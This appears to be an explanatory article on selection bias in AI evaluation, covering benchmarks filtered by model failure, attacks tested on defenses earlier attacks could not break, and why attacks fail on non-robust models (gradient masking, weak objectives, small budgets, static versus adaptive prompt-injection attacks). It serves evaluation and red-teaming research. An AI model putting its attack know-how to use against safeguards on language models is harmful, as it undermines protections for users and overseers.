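# Choosing evaluation targets because existing attacks or models fail on them, and the bias this creates

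## What it means to choose a test because something failed on it

Researchers evaluate an AI system by giving it a set of questions or by attacking it to try to make it misbehave. They have to choose which questions and systems to include, and they commonly choose those on which current methods fail. People who invent an attack try it on models that older attacks could not break, and people who build a question set remove the questions that a current model already answers correctly. There are good reasons for both practices, but selecting targets because something failed on them also affects the measured results.

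An early case involves image classifiers, programs that label pictures and can be made to give the wrong label by small, deliberate changes to the pixels. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed a protection called defensive distillation, in which one network learns the task in the usual way and a second network of the same design learns from the first network's output probabilities instead of the original labels. On one of the paper's two networks, the success rate of an existing attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) presented three new attacks and used defensive distillation as their case study. The new attacks succeeded against it, though earlier attacks had nearly always failed. Carlini and Wagner also compared old and new attacks on unprotected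 networks, so their evidence does not rest only on the target where earlier attacks had nearly always failed.

The best-known set of questions chosen this way is probably *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert-written academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Contributors first put each question to several of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with one exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go forward with one correct answer, to allow for lucky guesses. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this filter and went on to human reviewers, and 2,500 made it into the exam. Models then scored low on it, which Phan and colleagues describe as "partially by design".

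### Targets, pools and baselines

The *target* of an evaluation is the thing it runs on, such as a distilled network under attack or a question set put to a chatbot. The *pool* is everything that could have been a target. A *baseline* is an existing attack, model or method that researchers compare with a new one. Carlini and Wagner's baselines were the attacks already published. The *selected set* is the part of the pool that researchers keep because a baseline failed on it.

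For the exam, the pool is every question that contributors tried on the models, and the selected set is the roughly 13,000 that stumped the models. Human reviewers later cut these to 2,500 based on quality, which is a different kind of selection. Even here, the pool's exact size is unclear, because the organizers encouraged contributors to adjust a question when a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The 70,000 attempts therefore probably represent fewer than 70,000 questions.

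For an attack paper, the pool is usually something like "all the defenses published so far", with no explicit list. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It lists a pool of 33 language models and defenses and compares 18 attack methods on it.

### Attacks, defenses and how to score them

An *attack* is a procedure for finding inputs that make a model do something its builders want to prevent. An attack on an image classifier may involve slightly changing pixel values until the model labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An attack on a chatbot may involve searching for a wording that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. A *defense* is a change to a model or system meant to make attacks fail. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish defenses that alter the model itself, such as extra safety training, from defenses outside it, such as a filter that screens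 incoming messages.

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the *threat model*, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, allowed changes and *attack budget* (the computation, queries or attempts available). In a typical threat model for images, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows every weight in the network, and may shift each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist that people who attack a defense stay within its stated threat model. A result outside those limits may be worth knowing, but it does not break the defense, because the defense's claims don't cover it.

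Evaluations rely mostly on two scores. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of attacked inputs, on which the attack reaches its goal. If 10 of 40 prompts draw out the forbidden answer, the rate is 25%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines *robust accuracy* as the fraction of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. Researchers usually can't check every change, so they run an attack and count the inputs the classifier still labels correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and the attack finds permitted changes that make it mislabel 35 of those 90. Measured robust accuracy is then 55%. The true figure is 55% or lower, since a better attack might cause more errors. A weak attack therefore overstates robust accuracy, and readers can't detect this from the score alone.

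How much we can learn from an attack's failure also depends on when the attack was designed. An *adaptive attack* is designed after the defense is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) treats such attacks as the accepted standard for evaluating a defense. A *static attack set* is a fixed list of attack inputs collected earlier, usually against other models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) has an example of each for prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The test suite AgentDojo comes with ready-made injection texts, which stay the same regardless of the defense. The paper's adaptive attacks rewrite the injection based on how the defended agent responds.

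For question sets, the *filter model* is the model whose wrong answers determine which questions enter the test. Papers often call it the adversary model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) use that term in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, and describe two ways to use such a model. In *adversarial filtering*, the builders start from an existing dataset and use an algorithm to remove the examples that are easy for the filter model. In *model-in-the-loop collection*, people write new questions while a model answers them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is close to model-in-the-loop collection, with up to six filter models for each question. Li (2026) notes in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that several recent benchmarks use a panel of models and drop any candidate question that at least a set number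 of them answer correctly.

### Two directions of selection

When an attack fails on a model, the model may be hard to fool, or the attack may suit it badly. Carlini and colleagues' account suggests that poor fit is common, because researchers developed existing attacks and tuned their default settings against earlier defenses, and those attacks may work poorly or not at all on a new one. Gradient masking, for example, can hide the gradients an attack follows without removing the inputs that fool the model. Choosing the models that survived an old attack therefore selects both robust models and badly tested ones. It may also select some that survived by luck and would do worse if tested again, which is regression to the mean. The old attack's results therefore probably overstate how robust the surviving models are.

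Selecting models because an old attack failed on them also makes a new attack's lead over the old one look larger than it would across the full pool of models. The old attack scores near zero on the selected models, so the new attack can hardly do worse. The selection also excludes models on which the old attack works and the new one fails, which would count against the new attack. The lead can be exaggerated even when the new attack's own success rate is lower on the selected models than across the pool, because some of them really are hard to break. A reader who sees only "from 1% to 60%" can't tell how much of the increase comes from a better attack and how much from the choice of models.

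According to Croce and colleagues, by 2020 researchers commonly tested new attacks on models from just two research groups, because those models had withstood many thorough evaluations. Croce and colleagues thought two models per dataset were too small a testbed.

Selecting questions because a model failed on them biases the test against that model. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) points out that any model that makes mistakes, however few, will score zero on a test collected from those mistakes, regardless of its ability. Sufficiently similar models will also do very badly, whatever their ability. In practice, the score is seldom exactly zero, because models answer the same question differently on different runs, but it is far below what the same model would score on the full pool of questions.

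Models related to the filter model, such as a later version from the same company or another model fine-tuned from the same base, tend to share its mistakes because they share some of its training. The filter deliberately selects questions that trigger those mistakes. An unrelated rival has an advantage because the filter removes questions that only the filter model could answer but keeps those that only the rival could. Phang and colleagues worry that such a set may be unduly hard for one class of models but not others, and that in the extreme case it may no longer measure the skill it was supposed to test. The comparison can then understate the abilities of the filter model and its relatives and make a newcomer's advance look bigger than it is.

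Papers differ on how much the choice of filter model matters. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a generator of multi-step research questions, uses a single model both to write the questions and to screen them for difficulty. The paper treats that model as a difficulty setting, since replacing it would move the threshold without changing the correct answers. This is a fair defense of the answer key, but it leaves open whether the threshold would move by the same amount for every model tested later. *SLU-2K* (2026), on sign language translation, describes a second screening by a different model, since a question may look hard only because of the first model's limitations or biases.

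### Why researchers select by failure anyway

People choose tests this way mostly because ordinary tests no longer separate models once the models become good enough. If two models score 96% and 97% on 1,000 questions, both answered at least 930 of them correctly, so the comparison depends on at most 70 questions. Phan and colleagues say they built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found the same problem when it audited six physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol, given four tries at each problem, solved more than 90% of the corrected portion of each benchmark. The paper calls for new, hard, properly checked tasks, and one obvious way to find hard tasks is to see what models get wrong.

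Checking takes money and time too. For the exam, models screened the questions first, so human experts had to read only about 13,000 of them. In *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023), which extends a test for social bias, people had to validate every sentence that went into the final set. Many of the sentences were stereotypes, and the validators usually belonged to the groups the stereotypes were about. Letting models pick out the difficult cases spared those people a lot of unpleasant reading. In attack research, Carlini and colleagues mention one re-evaluation of published defenses in which the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as they did attacking them. Anyone facing that much work will spend their time on the defenses that still look good.

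If every known attack already succeeds against an unprotected network, we learn little from another success there, though Carlini and colleagues recommend the test as a check that a new attack works at all. A defense, by contrast, amounts to a claim that *no* attack within the threat model will succeed. One success refutes that claim, regardless of why the attacker picked that defense. Carlini and Wagner's result against defensive distillation is a refutation of this kind, so selection does not weaken it. Selection becomes a problem for claims about amounts, such as how many points stronger one attack is than another, or how much of some kind of task today's models can do. Those claims depend on the whole pool of targets or tasks, which a selected set represents poorly.

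### Leaks, fixed rules and selective reporting

Three other problems resemble selection by failure but need different remedies. The best known is leakage, where test questions get into training data. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) notes that leakage makes the affected models score too high. Selection by failure makes the filter model score too low, and one test set can have both problems. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam keep a private set of questions to detect models that have overfitted to the public ones. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it cannot correct for selection if the private questions went through the same screening.

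Many benchmarks also exclude data by a fixed rule. A test of recommendation software, for example, may keep only users with enough recorded purchases. This narrows what the test describes, which can matter, but the rule doesn't depend on how any model performed. Li distinguishes this from filtering based on model outputs, which can bias a comparison against the models used in the filtering and any models related to them.

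Selective reporting happens after the results are in, for example when researchers run a method on twenty targets and publish only the eight where it did well. Tramèr and colleagues address this concern by stating that they reported on every defense they initially selected. They chose their thirteen defenses because reviewers at major conferences had accepted them and because each illustrated a distinct idea. A team that selects targets by failure can name its filter model, publish every score and still have a biased comparison, because it made the choice that caused the bias before it first ran the new method.

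## How choosing by failure shifts the numbers

Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of a pool of 1,000 questions correctly, and someone builds a test from the 200 questions A missed. A scores zero on this test by construction. B's score depends on how much its mistakes overlap with A's. If B missed 120 of the same 200 questions, it answered the other 80 correctly and scores 40%. The test then shows B 40 points ahead of A, even though the two models are equally accurate on the full pool.

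### The size of the false lead

The overlap in this example corresponds to a correlation *r* of 0.5 between the two models' scores, where each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0. *r* is 1 if the models miss exactly the same questions, and 0 if B is equally likely to miss a question whether or not A misses it.

Write *a* for the accuracy the two models share. Each column of ones and zeros has variance *a*(1 − *a*), so the covariance between them is *r* × *a*(1 − *a*), and both models are right on a share *a*² + *r* × *a*(1 − *a*) of the questions. Subtracting this from *a* gives the share on which B is right and A is wrong, which simplifies to *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). A is wrong on a share 1 − *a* of the pool, and dividing by that gives the result:

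B's score on the questions A missed = *a*(1 − *r*)

With *a* = 0.8 the formula gives these scores:

| Correlation *r* | B's score on the questions A missed | B's score on the questions A got right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 95% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

A scores zero on the questions it missed, so the middle column also shows B's false lead over A. In every row, B's two scores average to 80% when the questions A got right are given four fifths of the weight. Readers can therefore recover the full-pool figure if the builder also reports scores on the discarded questions.

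Selection lowers B's score by *a* × *r* from its true value and inflates B's lead over A by *a*(1 − *r*), so one error grows as the other shrinks. When the models are near-copies, both score close to zero, but the comparison between them is fair. B's score is accurate when the models have nothing in common, but its lead is then too large by the full 80 points.

The models need not be equally accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for how often two models are wrong together, and uses it to study one model checking another. Suppose A is right 80% of the time, B is right 70% of the time, and *r* is still 0.5. On A's misses, B scores about 24% and A scores 0%, so B looks 24 points better even though it is 10 points worse overall.

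### How similar real models are

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 current models and found an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of mostly solved benchmarks and 0.38 on the harder MMLU-Pro. For two models with 80% accuracy, those correlations imply false leads of roughly 43 and 50 points. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and offered the rule of thumb that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about the variance of one model's score. This implies *r* ≈ 0.5 for equally accurate models. Gorbett and colleagues found a lower correlation, about 0.25, when open-weight models judged whether claims were true, which would raise the false lead to 60 points at 80% accuracy.

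*r* depends on the pool of questions as well as on how similar the two models are. If half the questions are trivial and half are impossible, any two models will agree on nearly everything, however differently they work. But questions that are hard for everyone don't explain all of the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at results from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, and found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time.

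Models from one developer are somewhat more alike than models from different developers. In Chen's data, the correlation is 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on the mixed benchmarks, but the gap nearly disappears on MMLU-Pro (0.40 against 0.38). At 80% accuracy, the larger gap would lower the score of a filter model's sibling by about six points more than an unrelated model's. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, checked for this effect directly. It chose its questions with a panel of models from five developers, then measured how each developer's scores shifted, relative to the others', on questions chosen without that developer's panel member. The relative shift was −0.014 for OpenAI's models and +0.022 for Google's, both smaller than the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04, although the benchmark's documentation still advises caution about panel models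 and their relatives.

Models that share only a developer are fairly loosely related, though. Phang and colleagues looked at models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as the filter. Almost all of these models fell several places in the rankings, and none rose. The formula predicts this when *r* is high for one pair of models and lower for the rest.

### Running the same model twice

The formula also covers a model whose answers change from one run to the next. Let B be a second run of A, and let *r* be the agreement between runs.

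Two models that each score 80% on a 1,000-question test can score very differently when rerun on only the questions they missed. A model that always solves the same 800 questions and never solves the other 200 will score zero on the rerun. A model that has an independent 80% chance of solving each question on each run will score 80% on average, because its earlier misses were due to chance.

Real models fall in between. Wang found that a U-shaped curve, the Beta(*a*, 1 − *a*) distribution, fits models' success rates on individual questions well. A model gets many questions right nearly always and some wrong nearly always, with fewer in the middle. Under that curve, the agreement between two runs is exactly 0.5, so a filter model with 80% accuracy would score about 40% when rerun on the questions it got wrong. Failures are more repeatable at lower temperatures, which make the model's word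 choices less random. On CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test, Wang found that differences between questions outweighed chance variation between answers at a temperature of 0.2, while the reverse was true at 0.8.

Rerunning the filter model, A, shows how much of a rival model B's lead is luck. Suppose the correlation between two runs of A is 0.7, and the correlation between A and B is 0.5. On the 200 questions A missed, B scores 40%, and a fresh run of A scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.7), or 24%. So 24 of B's 40 points came from A's bad luck on its first run. The other 16 come from questions that A tends to miss and B doesn't, so rerunning A won't remove them. Those 16 points are still misleading about which model is better overall, because the test left out the equally large set of questions that B tends to miss and A doesn't.

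### An attack that fails twenty times

Attack evaluations have the same problem, often with fewer trials. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time on each of 100 identical models, and a team tries 20 requests per model, the chance that all 20 fail on a given model is 0.9^20, or about 12%. About 12 of the 100 models will therefore look unbreakable.

A second team then tests a new attack, also with a true success rate of 10%, on only the 12 models that resisted the old one. The new attack succeeds on about 24 of 240 attempts, compared with 0 of 240 for the old attack on the same models. The new attack appears 10 points better, and a standard significance test would put the odds of so large a difference arising by chance below one in ten million. But that test assumes the models were chosen without looking at the old attack's results, and these were chosen because the old attack failed on them.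 If the second team reran the old attack on the same 12 models with new requests, it would also succeed about 24 times.

Twenty failures in a row rule out, at the usual 95% level, only success rates above about 14%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to safety tests, building on a 1983 result by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about trials in which nothing goes wrong. If a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no misbehavior below 5%. That chance applies to each model separately, so if 100 such models were each tested this way, about five would still show no misbehavior.

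The example treats all requests as alike, but they differ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that varies from prompt to prompt and depends on how many tries the attacker gets. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They examined a published comparison that counted a new method as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, but gave the older method only one response. It reported success rates of 89% for the new method and 31% for the older one. Unequal tries would make the selection bias much worse. If the new attack in the example got ten tries per request, each with a 10% chance of success, it would score about 65% on the 12 surviving models, while an attack that is just as good per try has a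 recorded score of zero.

### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

The old attack's rise from 0% back to 10% on the 12 surviving models is an example of regression to the mean. Francis Galton described this effect in the nineteenth century after noticing that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* attributes it to random measurement error combined with a first value far from the average, and notes that the expected change is larger when the first value is further from the average. In the simplest case, the expected second measurement is the average plus *r* times the first measurement's distance from the average. With an average of 80%, a first score of zero and *r* = 0.5, the result is 40%, which equals *a*(1 − *r*).

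Medicine has long dealt with this problem. *The need to control for regression to the mean* points out that people usually seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so almost any treatment, even a useless one, will seem to help. Trials include a placebo group to measure how much patients would have improved anyway. Testing a new attack on models that the old attack failed to break is like treating patients at their worst, and rerunning the old attack on those models serves the same purpose as the placebo group.

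A closer parallel comes from studies of unconscious perception. Psychologists tested whether people had consciously noticed a stimulus, kept only those who failed the test, and then checked whether they still responded to the stimulus. *Regressive research* considers the extreme case of an awareness test whose results are random. The "unaware" group is then a random sample of all participants and responds just as strongly as the rest, which looks like evidence of unconscious perception. Similarly, if an 80% accurate model has *r* = 0 between runs, the questions it fails are a random sample of the pool, and it scores 80% on them the next time.

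The same effect is called the winner's curse when it applies to the top scorer. The winner of a noisy comparison probably had some luck, so its score is probably too high. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this in prompt tuning, where developers try many prompts on a set of questions and report the best one's score. In tests with 11 open-weight models, the winner's score could be too optimistic, and correcting for this could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped at all. In the attack example, the winners are the 12 models with perfect records. A developer who picked one of them for its 0% attack success rate would get a model that fails 10% of the time, like all the others.

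### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The example above is extreme because every model in it is equally weak. In a more realistic pool, some models really are robust, and the question is how many weak ones slip through with them. Take 100 models, of which 10 never give in and 90 give in 10% of the time. A team keeps the models on which the old attack never succeeded, and runs an equally strong new attack on them:

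| Requests per model | Weak models that survive | Weak models as a share of survivors | New attack's false lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53 | 84% | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 31 | 76% | 7.6 points |
| 20 | 11 | 52% | 5.2 points |
| 50 | 0.5 | 4% | 0.4 points |

With 50 requests per model, the problem has almost gone. With five, the "robust" group consists mostly of weak models that got lucky.

Testing more models makes it more likely that at least one will resist an attack by luck. If an attack has a 10% chance of success on each request, the chance that at least one of five identical models resists all 20 requests is about 48%, and with 100 models it is practically certain. A looser cutoff reduces the bias. If the team in the original example also kept models on which the old attack succeeded once in 20 tries, it would keep about 39 of the 100, with an average recorded success rate of 3.4%, and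 the new attack's false lead would shrink from 10 points to about 6.6.

Screening on very few trials is common because trials cost money. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) chose some of its task families by giving the model Sonnet 5 three sample problems from each. It kept a family if the model failed at least two of the three at a 1% error tolerance and at least one at a 5% tolerance. Under the first condition alone, a family in which the model solves 70% of problems would get in about one time in five. The evaluation used newly generated problems, so the unlucky failures from the screening don't count toward Sonnet 5's score, but the choice of families still depends on what one model found difficult.

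The random part of the bias disappears if failures are fully repeatable, because the baseline's zero on the selected targets is then its true score there. It also disappears if researchers measure both methods again on the selected targets, using results that played no part in the selection. For attacks, this means new requests as well as new runs, since a model that always refuses the same 20 requests may still comply with others. Even then, a new attack that scores 10 points higher than the baseline on 12 hard models may still do worse on the other 88.

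### A measured case: ImageNet-v2

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured how much noisy selection had distorted ImageNet-v2, a widely used test set. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had built it to check whether years of progress on the original ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs used to test image classifiers, would carry over to new photographs. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-v2, and nobody could fully explain the drop.

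Recht and colleagues had tried hard to make the new photographs as easy as the old ones. They measured easiness by selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that a photograph matches a given label. They gathered candidates from the photo site Flickr, showed most of them to about 10 annotators each, and picked photographs so that the distribution of selection frequencies in each category matched ImageNet's. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range.

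Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is. The Flickr candidates were generally less clear than ImageNet's photographs, which had already been through a quality filter. A Flickr picture that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely to have scored too high by chance, and an ImageNet picture with the same score was more likely to have scored too low. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins from two piles, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads every time and be matched with rigged coins.

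To measure the bias, Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgments from 40 annotators per photograph. ImageNet-v2 had looked slightly easier than ImageNet in the original data, with an average selection frequency of 73% against 71%. In the new data it was clearly harder, at 80.7% against 85.2%.

They then estimated how classifiers would have scored if the two sets had really matched. The original gap, averaged over classifiers, was 11.7 points. Reweighting the photographs by the new readings reduced it to 5.7 points. Readings from 40 annotators still contain some noise, so they corrected for it in two ways. The jackknife, a standard statistical technique, gave a gap of 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true selection frequencies gave 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. By the last estimate, about 70% of the original gap came from how the photographs were chosen.

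The new annotators were better paid and more carefully screened than the original ones, which might have affected the result, so Engstrom and colleagues also looked for the bias in the original data. When they used five annotators per photograph instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise causes the gap. When they selected photographs with some of the annotators and checked them with the rest, the first group's readings were 2 to 3 points too high. Both checks support the explanation, though the original data had too few annotators to measure the size of the effect precisely.

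Before the correction, each point gained on ImageNet went with a gain of about 1.13 points on ImageNet-v2, which looked like evidence that researchers had not simply tuned their classifiers to the old test. After the correction, the figure was 1.01 ± 0.09, so the extra gain may not exist.

Sets like ImageNet-A consist of photographs that a classifier got wrong, but ImageNet-v2's builders selected photographs that looked easy. As a result, the ImageNet-v2 photographs turned out harder than they had looked. Questions selected because they looked hard should instead turn out easier for the filter model on a second try. Engstrom and colleagues think selection might also explain part of the remaining 3.6-point gap, because they did not model how some annotators accept almost anything and others very little. The rest could reflect real differences between the old and new photographs, or some overfitting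 to the original test.

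## Why an attack can fail on a model that is not robust

A model is robust within a threat model if no input the attacker may use causes an error. A failed attack shows only that one search did not find an input that causes an error. If an attacker may change each brightness value in a 32-by-32-pixel color photo by up to 8/255, there are as many as 17^3072 images to choose from, a number with 3,780 digits, and an attack tests only a tiny fraction of them.

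*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's *obscurity* to an attack as the gap between the model's true risk and the risk the attack measures. One of the paper's examples is a competition-winning defense that cleans up images before a classifier labels them. The defended classifier kept 75% accuracy when the attack worked from a copy of the classifier without the cleaning step, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the attack worked on the whole system. Nobody can calculate obscurity directly, because that would require knowing the true risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking an easier question instead, whether the attack would find inputs that fool the model if such inputs existed.

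### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which measure how the model's scores change when a pixel changes slightly. The attack adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the correct label's score, recalculates the gradients and repeats. Gradient masking makes the gradients useless for finding inputs that fool the model, but those inputs still exist.

Suppose a classifier reads a single brightness value between 0 and 1 and answers "dark" up to 0.6 and "bright" above it. The input is 0.55, the correct answer is "dark", and the attacker may change the value by at most 0.1. If the model's score rises smoothly with brightness, an attack that follows the slope upward soon passes 0.6 and succeeds.

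Now suppose the model first rounds the input up to the next tenth. The score becomes a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps. At 0.55 the slope is zero, so the attack stays where it is and the evaluator records the model as robust. But rounding hasn't changed the model's answer to any input. Any value above 0.6 and up to 0.65 still gets the answer "bright", because it rounds up to 0.7. The values that fool the model make up a quarter of the attacker's range, so ten random guesses would find one about 94% of the time.

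Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, criticized CLEVER, a method that estimates how large a change a model can withstand by sampling slopes near an input. He used the example of a staircase function with 255 steps, where CLEVER would find only slopes of zero and rate even a fragile model as highly robust. This kind of rounding is common in practice. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that it makes models compressed to low numerical precision look resistant to gradient attacks, although attacks prepared on the full-precision version often work on them.

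*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defense can cause the problem: the slopes can be missing or wrong, as with rounding; they can vary at random; or they can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large over a very long calculation. Defensive distillation makes the slopes missing or wrong because it pushes the network's final scores to extremes where the calculation breaks down numerically. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that defensive distillation had 95% robust accuracy under the original attack and 1% after this numerical problem was corrected.

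The scale of a classifier's final scores can alone determine whether an attack succeeds, even though dividing them all by the same positive number never changes which label ranks first. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, rescaled one classifier's scores this way and found that a standard attack went from nearly useless to fairly effective.

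### An objective that does not track success

An attack program tries to raise or lower a number, called its objective, that is supposed to measure how close the attack is to fooling the model. Tramèr and colleagues found that many evaluations used an objective that measured this poorly. An attack with such an objective can fail even if the program finds the best possible value.

This mistake is common with defenses that include a detector. An attack must change the label and get past the detector, but evaluators sometimes use an objective that covers only the label, and the detector then catches nearly every attack. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that caught 99.7% of such attack images while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. The same detector caught none once the objective included getting past it.

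*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports an evaluation whose attack pushed images away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected its mistake, which made the defense look better.

A good attack objective is harder to find for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that there is no formula for harmfulness, so automated attacks often maximize something simpler, such as the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to help. A model can open that way and then say nothing harmful. Text also changes in whole words or word pieces, so gradients are a poor guide for the search. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find better attacks on language models than programs do, whereas programs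 do better on image classifiers. A failed automated search is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

### Too small a budget

Pintor and colleagues retested a defense that combines several networks and that its developers had tested with a 10-step attack. Robust accuracy was 48% at 10 steps and 0% at 100. Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a threat model seldom justifies stopping an attack early.

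The amount of computation required is an obstacle to attacking language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GCG, a widely used attack that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one string of 20 tokens (the word pieces a model reads). Many evaluators run attacks like this with much less computation.

A small budget can also exaggerate how much a defense helps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a document-search model before and after training on attack examples. The drop in attack success was much larger when the attack ran for at most 128 steps than when it ran for up to 512 steps and tried more candidates at each step. If a defense mainly slows the attack's search, a short search will miss most of what a longer one would find.

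Two proposals would make attack budgets easier to compare. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) recommends reporting how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate, such as 90%, because two attacks with similar success rates on the first try can need very different numbers of attempts to reach that rate. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox, records the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling replies to it. In some attacks almost all the effort goes into the prompt, and in others into the replies.

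### Randomness

Some defenses randomly resize or pad each image before classifying it, so the gradients an attack follows differ from one run to the next. An attack that relies on a single run may be following noise. Uesato and colleagues tested one such defense with its developers' strongest attack, which used 21 fixed combinations of resizing and padding, and accuracy stayed at 36%. An attack that took new random draws throughout the search reduced accuracy to 1%. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing for this problem by switching the randomness off, because if the attack still fails, the randomness was not what stopped it.

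A language model's replies are usually random, so an evaluator who checks only the most likely reply can miss harmful ones that turn up one time in twenty. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding repeated sampling to attacks raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points and could change which of several models ranked as safest.

### Attacks made for other models

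Researchers tuned existing attacks on earlier defenses, so an off-the-shelf attack may fail on a new defense even if that defense is not robust. Carlini and colleagues therefore see very little value in testing defenses this way.

Suppose 10 of 100 new defenses are robust, and an off-the-shelf attack fails on those 10 and on 63 of the other 90. A defense that withstands this attack has a 10 in 73 chance of being robust, or about 14%, which is only slightly higher than the 10% chance it had before the test. If a tailored attack fails on the 10 robust defenses and on only 9 of the others, a defense that withstands it has a 10 in 19 chance of being robust, or about 53%, so the tailored attack's failure is much stronger evidence of robustness.

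Even an adaptive attack can be poorly suited to the defense it is tested on. Tramèr and colleagues found that defense developers often reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defense, without working out how to adapt it to their own.

An attack can also fail because of the software that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the same attack from different code libraries, scoring each by how close it came to the best results any attack had achieved. One version scored 90.9% and another 26%. Pintor and colleagues found that several popular libraries returned the last image of the search even when only an earlier one had fooled the model, so evaluators saw a failure when the attack had succeeded.

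Static attack sets have the same weakness because their prompts can't change. Nasr and colleagues say that developers of language-model defenses commonly reuse lists of prompts that worked on earlier models. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, found that one such set succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense. Any defense added to that model would appear to stop nearly every attack.

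Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses against prompt injection. One puts markers around the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found adaptive success rates of up to 50% for defenses that had done well on static tests. But it ran the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases per model, so the rate across all cases is probably lower.

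### Scoring each input by its worst result

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly. One attack fools it only on the first 50, and another only on the last 50. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can use both can fool it on all 100, so the correct figure is 0%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an input as a failure if *any* attack succeeds on it, and only then averaging over inputs. Taking the lower of the two attacks' averages would give 50%.

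The two attacks are equally strong over the full set, but the second would look 100 points better if they were compared only on the 50 images where the first failed.

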